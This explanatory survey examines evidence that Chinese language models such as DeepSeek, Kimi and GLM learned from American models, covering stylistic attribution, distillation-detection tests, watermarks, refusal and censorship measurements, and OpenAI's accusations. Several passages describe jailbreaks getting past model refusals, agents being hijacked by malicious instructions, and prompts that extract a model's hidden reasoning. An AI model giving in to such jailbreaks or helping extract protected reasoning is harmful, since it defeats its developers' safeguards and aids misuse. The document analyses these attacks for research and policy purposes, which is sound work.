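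Unlike a species, which has one line of descent, a language model can learn from dozens of others. A tree program will also place every model next to another, whether or not one learned from the other. A change between two versions of the same model is still more informative than a single resemblance. Shared web data and common tasks would affect both versions in much the same way, so they are less likely to explain a sudden move towards Gemini, though a new mix of DeepSeek's own data could.

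The most extensive test of this kind uses language models as the classifiers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies and laboratories each write about 75 English stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The researchers then asked models from five other companies or the same companies which model had written each text, without offering a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon identified the company correctly for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, the best of the three was right only 35% of the time.

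All three wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by MiniMax M3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT, as well as most texts by Grok 4.7, from the US company xAI.

A classifier that does not recognise a new model may just name a famous one. Desai and colleagues think this explains most cases in which the classifiers attributed open models' texts to Claude, because the classifiers cited few of Claude's distinctive traits in them. In texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, the classifiers noted the same dry wit as in Claude's, and Argon also noted Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. They found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shifts, even after the researchers removed the dense style that recent models share.

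This is the best stylistic evidence that a named Chinese model moved towards an American one, though the group claims only that it is "consistent with" reports of distillation. It also differs from how the models identify themselves. Kimi K2.5 often called itself Claude, but Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi's texts to Moonshot.

A model's style can also change without any training. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, let Claude Sonnet write the first four replies of a conversation and had a DeepSeek model write the rest. The share of DeepSeek's replies that a classifier recognised as not Claude's fell from 97% to 72%, because DeepSeek had started to imitate the earlier replies. Using saved ChatGPT conversations as test prompts, with ChatGPT's replies left in, could therefore make any model look more like ChatGPT.

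### Testing for a particular teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, made the comparison between versions into a formal test. They take answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the suspected student predicts each one, compared with an earlier version of the same model:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

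The loss is averaged over tokens, as in training, so a high score means that the student has become much better than its earlier version at predicting that teacher's text. Suppose the student's loss is 0.5 on Llama's answers and 0.8 on R1's. The loss on Llama's answers may be lower only because they are easy for any model to predict. If the earlier version's losses were 0.55 and 1.2, the student improved by 0.05 on Llama's answers and by 0.4 on R1's, which suggests that R1 was the teacher.

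The researchers trained 24 students on answers from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved at maths. Their test picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19, where random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Counting shared word sequences, a method that needs only text, identified the teacher of every student trained on Llama, a third of those trained on Qwen and none of those trained on GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model.

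It was harder to tell whether any of the candidates had been a model's teacher. The test detected a teacher in 13 of the 19 cases. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, any detection was a false accusation. There were no false accusations in the 19 cases when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but there were 5 (26%) when they had used students of different teachers. Someone investigating a company's secret use of Claude would often have to set the threshold the second way, since few models have openly trained on Claude's answers.

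The test also depends on reasoning traces. It identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models known to have trained on R1's answers, but it missed all seven when it had only R1's final answers. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, so the test is weakest for one of the teachers that matter most in these accusations.

Rawat and colleagues applied the test to two Chinese models. It ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which would mean one Chinese company learned from another. For R1, it ranked o1 and an earlier QwQ model among the most likely teachers.

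They also looked for o1's habit of often using unusual characters by measuring how much worse a model predicted o1's text when they replaced those characters with plain codes. The gap was 0.06 to 0.07 for student models they had trained on o1 and 0.94 for R1. R1's large figure may partly reflect the old, small DeepSeek model that served as its reference, since the gap for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B was 0.83 when they compared it with the much older GPT-2 XL but 0.32 with its smaller variant, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project.

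This test needs the student's word probabilities, which outsiders can get by downloading an open model. To detect distillation from a student's text alone, a company can mark its own model's answers in advance. It makes some word choices slightly more frequent according to a secret rule, and a student that trains on enough of those answers comes to favour the same choices. The company then collects text from the suspected student and counts the favoured words. *Watermark Basins* (2026) identifies only one earlier method that works this way.

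In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a Llama model trained on marked answers to 40,000 prompts picked up the mark. The test also flagged slightly more than the intended 1% of texts from students trained on unmarked answers, and the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold. Stronger marks are easier to detect but make the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) reduces this loss of quality by using a stand-in model to predict which word choices a student will learn.

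Marks cannot help with answers that a company never marked, and Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can weaken or remove marks. If a mark survived in a Chinese model, it would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the American company's text, but it would not show how the developer obtained that text.

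## Tests of refusals, values and political answers in Chinese models

A model can write like Claude and still comply with requests that Claude would refuse. Government institutes and independent researchers have sent harmful requests and political questions to released Chinese models and compared the replies with those of American models. Most of the Chinese models refuse openly harmful requests, as an American assistant would, but many comply when pressed. On Chinese politics, several follow quite different rules from the American models.

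### Refusals before and after pressure

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, of the safety organisation FAR.AI, sent DeepSeek V4 Pro requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). It refused every plainly worded request, but their attempts to get around its refusals succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the same weakness in older DeepSeek models. In September 2025 it compared three of them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also gave malicious instructions to agents, which carry out tasks with software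 tools. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as those running on leading US models.

CAISI is not a neutral party. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is more favourable. CAISI sent the model 30 cyber requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No publicly available attack hijacked it as an agent, though it resisted CAISI's own attacks less well than closed US models did.

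GLM-5.2 was much less cautious when the request mentioned no harmful purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and it never refused. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports similar behavior from Kimi K3 the following month, when the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. A model that had learned to refuse from examples of openly harmful requests would behave this way regardless of who wrote the examples.

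CAISI compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and US models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filter that Z.ai might use. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 as they are offered to the public, including any classifiers their developers run outside the model. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models, but some of that gap may be due to the US developers' filters.

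Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, measured how often models first refused and, separately, how well those refusals held up under pressure. They used 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, and when a model refused one, a program reworded it up to 64 times to try to get the same help. In English, 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals gave way. Claude and Gemini refused fairly often and held out much better. Across the models, how often a model first refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals held up. Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

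Chinese models also differ greatly from one another. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They counted how often each model repeated a claim, either intact or made worse, and how often it challenged the claim as false or questionable. Claude Opus 5 repeated 13% of the claims and challenged 81%. Kimi K3 came closest to the Claude models, at 25% and 74%. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated 62%, similar to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash at 64%, and GLM 5.2 repeated 76% and challenged only 5%.

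Kimi K3's result fits the evidence from its style and from its sometimes calling itself Claude. But GLM 5.2 has also called itself Claude, and it behaved nothing like Claude in this test. Some of Kimi's caution may also come from a company's filter rather than the model, since Quelle and colleagues could not separate what a model had learned from what a filter had blocked.

### What China's rules require

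A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot simply adopt an American assistant's answers about politics. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes how China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI and 2022 rules on algorithms require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". The rules also require developers to give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Liu and colleagues summarise the content rules as a duty to restrict material that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

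Developers must also register public-facing AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Before launch, they submit documentation and undergo a security assessment. Technical standards turn the broad rules into tests that a product must pass. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia.

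Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, regards these rules as a tool of political control, not safety in the Western sense. His report argues that Chinese AI threatens US national security, so his reading of the rules is hostile, but the phrases he quotes are specific enough to predict how a compliant chatbot should behave. A company can comply by training the model, filtering the inputs and outputs of its own service, or both.

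### Answers about Chinese politics

The best-known comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), which put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. According to the press release, reposted by the forum SciVillage (2026), the questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The others were three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2, one of them "uncensored".

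CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu argue that technology and markets cannot fully explain them. If the Chinese models were just weaker, or made for customers with different interests, they should have done about as badly on the less sensitive questions.

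ChatGLM came close to ChatGPT in the Tsinghua group's general safety test, so the same family of models could resemble American models on ordinary harms but not on politics. However, Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and most of the models they tested are now several generations old.

Liu and colleagues used newer models and a stricter design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as petitions. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, which placed the activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the US models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the share of English requests that each group refused.

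| Setting of the request | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

In one case, Kimi wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people. For requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% when the user only wanted to express a view to 53.7% when the user wanted to mobilise others. For requests that opposed the government, they rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism. But the models fit this pattern only roughly, since they still refused about 42% of requests that only criticised the government.

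The models could distinguish simple criticism from mobilising requests. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the simple criticism as non-mobilising. Doubao sometimes refused to classify a request, but only when it concerned organising people in China.

Quelle and colleagues ran a related test on the newest models, asking for social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded claims that the Chinese government would dislike, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These are the shares of each set that each model wrote up without weakening the facts or claims.

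| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 is a surprising exception, because its developer, Z.ai, is subject to the same law as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Z.ai may rely more on filters in its own products, which this test might not have reached, but the figures are not enough to confirm that.

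American models also show the pattern to some extent. The US models in Liu and colleagues' test refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Fortune (2026) reports a similar finding by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Working from Australia, the board sent ten commercial models identical political prompts about ten countries. US models sometimes behaved as though the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere, which the board calls "censorship-by-proxy".

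### The language of the question

CAISI scores models by the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points they agree with when asked about a subject. In CAISI's late-2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI's September report found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as US models, but its scores are not comparable with these because CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two evaluations.

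Liu and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite, partly because the models refused less directly in Chinese. The Chinese models' extra refusals for requests set in China were about 62 points in English and 42 points smaller in Chinese. But 23% of their political answers in Chinese avoided the request by recommending official channels or adding so many qualifications that they gave little help, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but did not remove it.

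CAISI measured what a model asserted, while Liu and colleagues measured whether it helped. A model could well refuse bluntly in English and repeat the official position in Chinese, so a test that uses only one language or counts only refusals would miss some of the political control.

Prompt language affects Western models too. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 Nature study by Waight and colleagues, which found that major language models rate governments more favourably when prompted in the national language of a country with tighter media control. Pretraining data includes state media, which make up a larger share of it in some languages than in others. A US model and a Chinese model could therefore both give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese without either having been trained on the other's outputs.

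Opinions about the Party are only a small part of a model's values. Researchers can test values more broadly by giving a model questions from an international survey and comparing its answers with those of each country's respondents. Here too the result can depend on the language. Suppose that 30% of Americans and 70% of Chinese respondents agree with a statement, and that a model agrees in 40% of its English answers and 60% of its Chinese ones. The model is closer to the Americans in English and to the Chinese respondents in Chinese, so researchers who asked only in English would conclude that it had American values. Researchers would also need to question a US model in both languages to see whether it shifts in the same way.

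There are reasons to expect either result. Remler argues that systems trained on Western data reflect liberal assumptions about free expression and individual autonomy, and he notes that Chinese military commentators raised the same concern in 2023. Liu and colleagues, however, cite studies that found ideological differences between models from different parts of the world. A Chinese model could plausibly share a US assistant's views on most subjects and Beijing's on a few. *Value Drifts* found that training on ordinary conversations with GPT-3.5 was enough to shift a model's opinions, and the conversations did not have to be about Taiwan or Xinjiang.

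### How both sets of answers fit in one model

A model's style and its political answers can come from different parts of its training data. Nearly every example teaches tone and format, so a few political examples would hardly change them. Political answers depend on a narrow group of prompts, and a developer can replace the answers to those prompts alone.

Google DeepMind stopped its student model's confusion about the date by replacing about 7% of Gemini's answers. This was one habit in one model, so it shows only that the share of replaced answers can be small. A Chinese company could likewise replace the answers to questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan and leave the rest of its data unchanged. Safety-Prompts, the Tsinghua group's training set, had no section on politics, which left room for this.

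DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved as one would expect after a narrow addition of this kind. It wrote up 96% of the uncontroversial claims, many of which were also about politics, but only 18% of the claims critical of China, so the low rate did not come from a general reluctance to write political posts.

In Liu and colleagues' test, the Chinese models refused 24% of requests set in foreign democracies, while the US models refused none. A filter that searched for Chinese place names would have let those requests through, so the refusals more likely come from training whose effects spread beyond its target, or from the models' general caution.

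Companies can also add political controls outside the model. Moonshot's servers, for example, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts that Quelle and colleagues sent to Kimi K3 about the claims critical of China. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) describe chatbot censorship as a continuation of earlier Chinese censorship, from the network blocks of the Great Firewall to the systems that platforms such as WeChat run themselves.

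That filter does not explain all of Kimi's behaviour. Even if the model had received the 55 blocked prompts and written up every one, its rate would have risen from 24% to only about 52%, still far below its 88% on uncontroversial claims. Kimi itself must have refused or softened many of the other prompts, unless Moonshot has another control that the researchers could not see.

### Why the tests cannot identify a source

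A Chinese model that declines to explain how to make a bomb may have learned this from Claude's refusals, from a public file of ChatGPT's answers, from examples its developer's staff wrote, or from the web. The refusal could read the same in every case. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which may have passed on knowledge indirectly.

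A model that had copied only a teacher's replies to plain requests would be easy to persuade to drop a refusal, because it had never seen the teacher resist a determined user. A model whose developer had done little safety work of its own would also be easy to persuade, so giving in under pressure does not show whether a model was distilled.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese law caused the political answers they measured, even though the law demands such answers. Models from different countries also differ in their training data, architecture and developers' choices about alignment. The paper suggests three possible causes that its experiment cannot separate: developers being overcautious because the rules are vague, safety training on other harms affecting political answers too, and the mix of text in the training data, including state media. Because US models are also cautious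 about China, a Chinese model might have learned a little of its reluctance from an American teacher. But a teacher that refused 22.9% of such requests is unlikely to be the source of most of a student's 86.1% refusal rate.

Comparisons between national groups of models are also fragile. Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models' extra refusals were concentrated on political requests rather than other requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for political requests. But with only four models on each side, there are 70 ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "US", and 17 of them give a difference at least that large. The difference also disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded. Changing the place names within a request gave a much firmer result, but it shows what triggers a refusal, not where the model learned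 to refuse.

A Chinese developer could try to find the source by repeating Google DeepMind's comparison of teachers on its own base model. Outsiders usually lack the data to do this.

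## OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek and DeepSeek's reply

Since January 2025, OpenAI has claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI can see which accounts queried its models, what they asked and what they received. Outside researchers cannot see these records, and OpenAI has not published them. In a Nature paper, DeepSeek denied only part of the accusation.

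### January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. R1 builds on V3 and adds training in step-by-step reasoning, which very few released models could do at the time. DeepSeek said R1 rivalled leading US models on a range of tests and had cost far less to build. On 27 January, US technology companies tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in market value.

Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made the most specific allegation. Its anonymous sources said that in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, and believed that these people "may be linked" to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI about the activity. The sources said it could breach OpenAI's terms, or could mean that the group was evading limits on how much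 data it could take. Bloomberg gave no figure for the amount of data, and its sources did not claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on it. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had gone further the day before, telling Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence.

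OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, which added that OpenAI had provided no proof. In its statement to Bloomberg, OpenAI said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of the evidence. OpenAI did say that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts involved, but it was referring to such attempts in general.

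In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

### DeepSeek's reply in Nature

The R1 paper appeared in Nature in September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about the kinds of data it had trained R1 on. GMT8 Press (2025) reported that DeepSeek also addressed the suspicion that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs in the paper's supplementary material.

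According to Particle's *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, DeepSeek said that R1 did not learn by copying other models' reasoning examples, but that its base model had learned from the web and so had probably absorbed some AI-generated text. DeepSeek also said, in a statement quoted in the Stanford transparency report, that some of those web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

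That admission could matter because chatbot text from the web could rival in volume anything collected through accounts. If a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and chatbots wrote 0.1% of them, that is 10 billion tokens of chatbot text. US agencies later accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" in total. However, a token usually has more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining, where it is one among trillions.

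DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, so it would still be true if DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to write ordinary chat answers, grade drafts or filter training text. It also leaves open whether DeepSeek's staff held OpenAI accounts.

The referees welcomed the openness. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face called it "a very welcome precedent". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve the algorithms, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If another laboratory ran the published method and its model learned to reason, that would show that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning, but it would not rule out that DeepSeek's training data included some.

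### OpenAI's letter to Congress

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a letter titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of US laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to a Taipei Times (2026) report based on a Bloomberg story.

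The letter's claims about DeepSeek's own staff are firmer than anything OpenAI said publicly in January 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hide where a request comes from. It also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond, according to The News International, which carried Reuters' report of the letter.

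Other passages concern Chinese developers in general. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that "Chinese actors" had moved beyond extracting chains of thought (reasoning traces) to running pipelines that combined "synthetic-data generation, large-scale data cleaning, and reinforcement-style preference optimisation". OpenAI did not say in that passage which company did what.

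In such a pipeline, synthetic data could pass on the US model's tone and wording, while preference optimisation could mostly pass on which answers that model rates highly, as with UltraFeedback.

Even if the US model only decides which existing texts to keep during data cleaning, it can change the student's habits. Suppose a developer has a million texts, of which 10% are carefully hedged, and the US model keeps 90% of the hedged ones and 45% of the others. Of the 495,000 texts left, 90,000 are hedged, or about 18%, so the share of hedged texts in the student's training data has almost doubled.

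If OpenAI's account of these pipelines is correct, they make copying harder to detect from a model's outputs. The account also extends the accusation beyond answers to judgements, which are closer to what researchers mean by alignment.

### The US agencies on V3 and R1

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy (quoted in CyberScoop).

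US agencies said DeepSeek had run an organised distillation campaign since late 2024 and used the results to train R1 and V3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the US models they listed as targets did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1.

| Date | DeepSeek release | US models on the agencies' list |
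|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| April 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The list also includes several GPT-4 variants, the only models on it that could have helped train the original V3 or R1. The others may have contributed to later versions, since DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for updated models. The Gemini previews came out shortly before R1-0528, the version in which Sam Paech found a shift from OpenAI's style towards Gemini's. The agencies' claim therefore fits the stylistic evidence for R1-0528 much better than it supports the accusation of January 2025.

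The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. Data Center Dynamics had already pointed out in January 2025 that the figure was based on chip rental prices and covered only one training run. Including what DeepSeek would have paid for US models' answers is unlikely to change it much. At $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens costs $10,000, less than 0.2% of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection makes more sense if it refers to what US companies spent on building the models that produced the answers.

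They said the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it had ordered them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### How four claims became one

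Later accounts have simplified the accusation. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, states that OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 had been partially trained on ChatGPT. But Microsoft had declined to comment, and the unnamed sources had described only withdrawals of data. After OpenAI's letter, Just Security treated it as "now clear" that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

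Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that independent reporting had corroborated its finding about R1. But the two news articles he cited are not independent of OpenAI. Nolan's article relays claims by Sacks and OpenAI and adds that OpenAI would not give details, and the Wall Street Journal's reports that OpenAI was investigating. Mahmood also cites V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled, though web text or a guess could produce the same behavior.

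People making this argument usually conflate four claims: that accounts linked to DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs, that DeepSeek trained V3 on them, that R1's reasoning came from them, and that the behaviour of DeepSeek's assistant came from them. Each could be true without the next, and the evidence gets weaker from the first claim to the last.

### Collecting outputs through accounts

OpenAI's claim is probably true. The company made it on the record to Congress, it matches what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw in autumn 2024, and Anthropic has made a similar accusation based on its own records. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found "strong evidence" that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models. She heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

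But most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with DeepSeek. The three agencies' advisory adds support, but SecureWorld notes that it draws on industry disclosures, so it is not a wholly separate source. No court has tested the records either. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

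Collecting a model's answers also does not prove that they were meant for distillation. Developers routinely run a rival's model on test questions to compare it with their own, which produces a large file of answers. OpenAI says the code was written to obtain outputs for distillation, but the quoted passages give no basis for that claim.

### Training V3 on the outputs

DeepSeek released V3 within months of the data withdrawals that Microsoft reportedly saw. That was enough time to use the model outputs in fine-tuning, but late to add them to the pretraining data. The timing makes the claim possible but doesn't show that anyone used the outputs.

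DeepSeek has in effect conceded that V3 learned something from OpenAI's models, because it says the web pages it collected contained their answers. The dispute is over whether it also trained V3 on answers obtained through the accounts. Neither what V3 calls itself nor its resemblance to GPT-4o can settle this, since both sources would provide the same kind of text.

OpenAI could test the difference because anyone can download V3's weights. It would take the answers it sent to the suspected accounts and have the same OpenAI model write fresh answers to similar questions. It would then compare V3 with an earlier DeepSeek model on each set, as in Rawat and colleagues' test. Suppose these are the average losses:

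| Model | Answers sent to the accounts | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier DeepSeek model | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| V3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

V3 has improved by 0.11 on the fresh answers, either because it is a better model or because its training data included ChatGPT text from the web. It has improved by 0.20 on the answers sent to the accounts. The extra 0.09 would suggest that V3 was trained on those answers, as long as they had not also reached the web. Finding no extra improvement would be weaker evidence, because a model may retain little of an answer that appeared once in its training data and nothing of one used only for grading. OpenAI is not known to have published such a comparison.

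Even if DeepSeek did train V3 on OpenAI model outputs, it is unclear how much they helped. Mahmood, who concedes that the effect is hard to estimate, argues that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady few months, which distillation would naturally produce but independent innovation would not. But a developer that read American research and got the best chips late could also stay a steady distance behind. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and says public information does not show how much it contributes.

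### The origin of R1's reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, so DeepSeek had a few months to query it before finishing R1. But OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have saved it and trained on it. Nolan suggests that o1's visible step-by-step answers could still have helped train a rival.

The US agencies say that DeepSeek got around the restriction by prompting models to narrate their internal reasoning step by step. According to The Next Web, the advisory includes jailbreaks that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. A model that answers such a prompt writes a new explanation, which may leave out the false starts and corrections in its original reasoning. A student model trained on these explanations would learn to present solutions neatly but might learn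 less about how to recover from errors.

DeepSeek says that R1 learned mainly through automated reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In a simple form of this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and each solution changes the model's weights by

change = η (r − b) ∇ log p(solution)

where η is the step size, r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and b is the average reward across the attempts. The last term is the direction that makes the solution more probable. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, b is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each correct solution with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. Every solution in the formula is the model's own writing. No teacher has to supply a reasoning trace.

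The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts, which makes every reward zero, so it learns nothing from the problem. At a 10% success rate, the chance of failing all 16 is 19%. A base model trained on web pages containing many worked solutions by ChatGPT could start from a higher rate, so OpenAI's models could have contributed to R1's reasoning even if DeepSeek's denial is entirely accurate. DeepSeek could also, in principle, have used OpenAI's final answers as the answer key, without copying any reasoning.

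Evidence from R1's text, such as Rawat and colleagues' preliminary result pointing to o1, is suggestive at best. In its letter, OpenAI implies that Chinese developers extracted chains of thought before moving on to other methods, but it does not name DeepSeek or R1 in that passage. It is therefore unproven that R1's reasoning came from OpenAI, and DeepSeek has offered a workable explanation of how R1 could have learned to reason without it.

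### The behaviour of DeepSeek's assistant

OpenAI and the US agencies accuse DeepSeek of taking capabilities, and have said very little about manner, refusals or values. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say DeepSeek targeted areas including legal work, writing out chains of thought, tasks governed by an API's rules, and functions carried out by agents. Answers in these areas would pass on some of the teacher model's tone but few of its refusals.

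FDD reports that OpenAI's letter mentioned potential efforts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons. A model trained on answers obtained that way would learn to answer requests that ChatGPT normally declines. CAISI's jailbreak tests suggest that DeepSeek's models did not inherit the resistance of OpenAI's models to jailbreaks.

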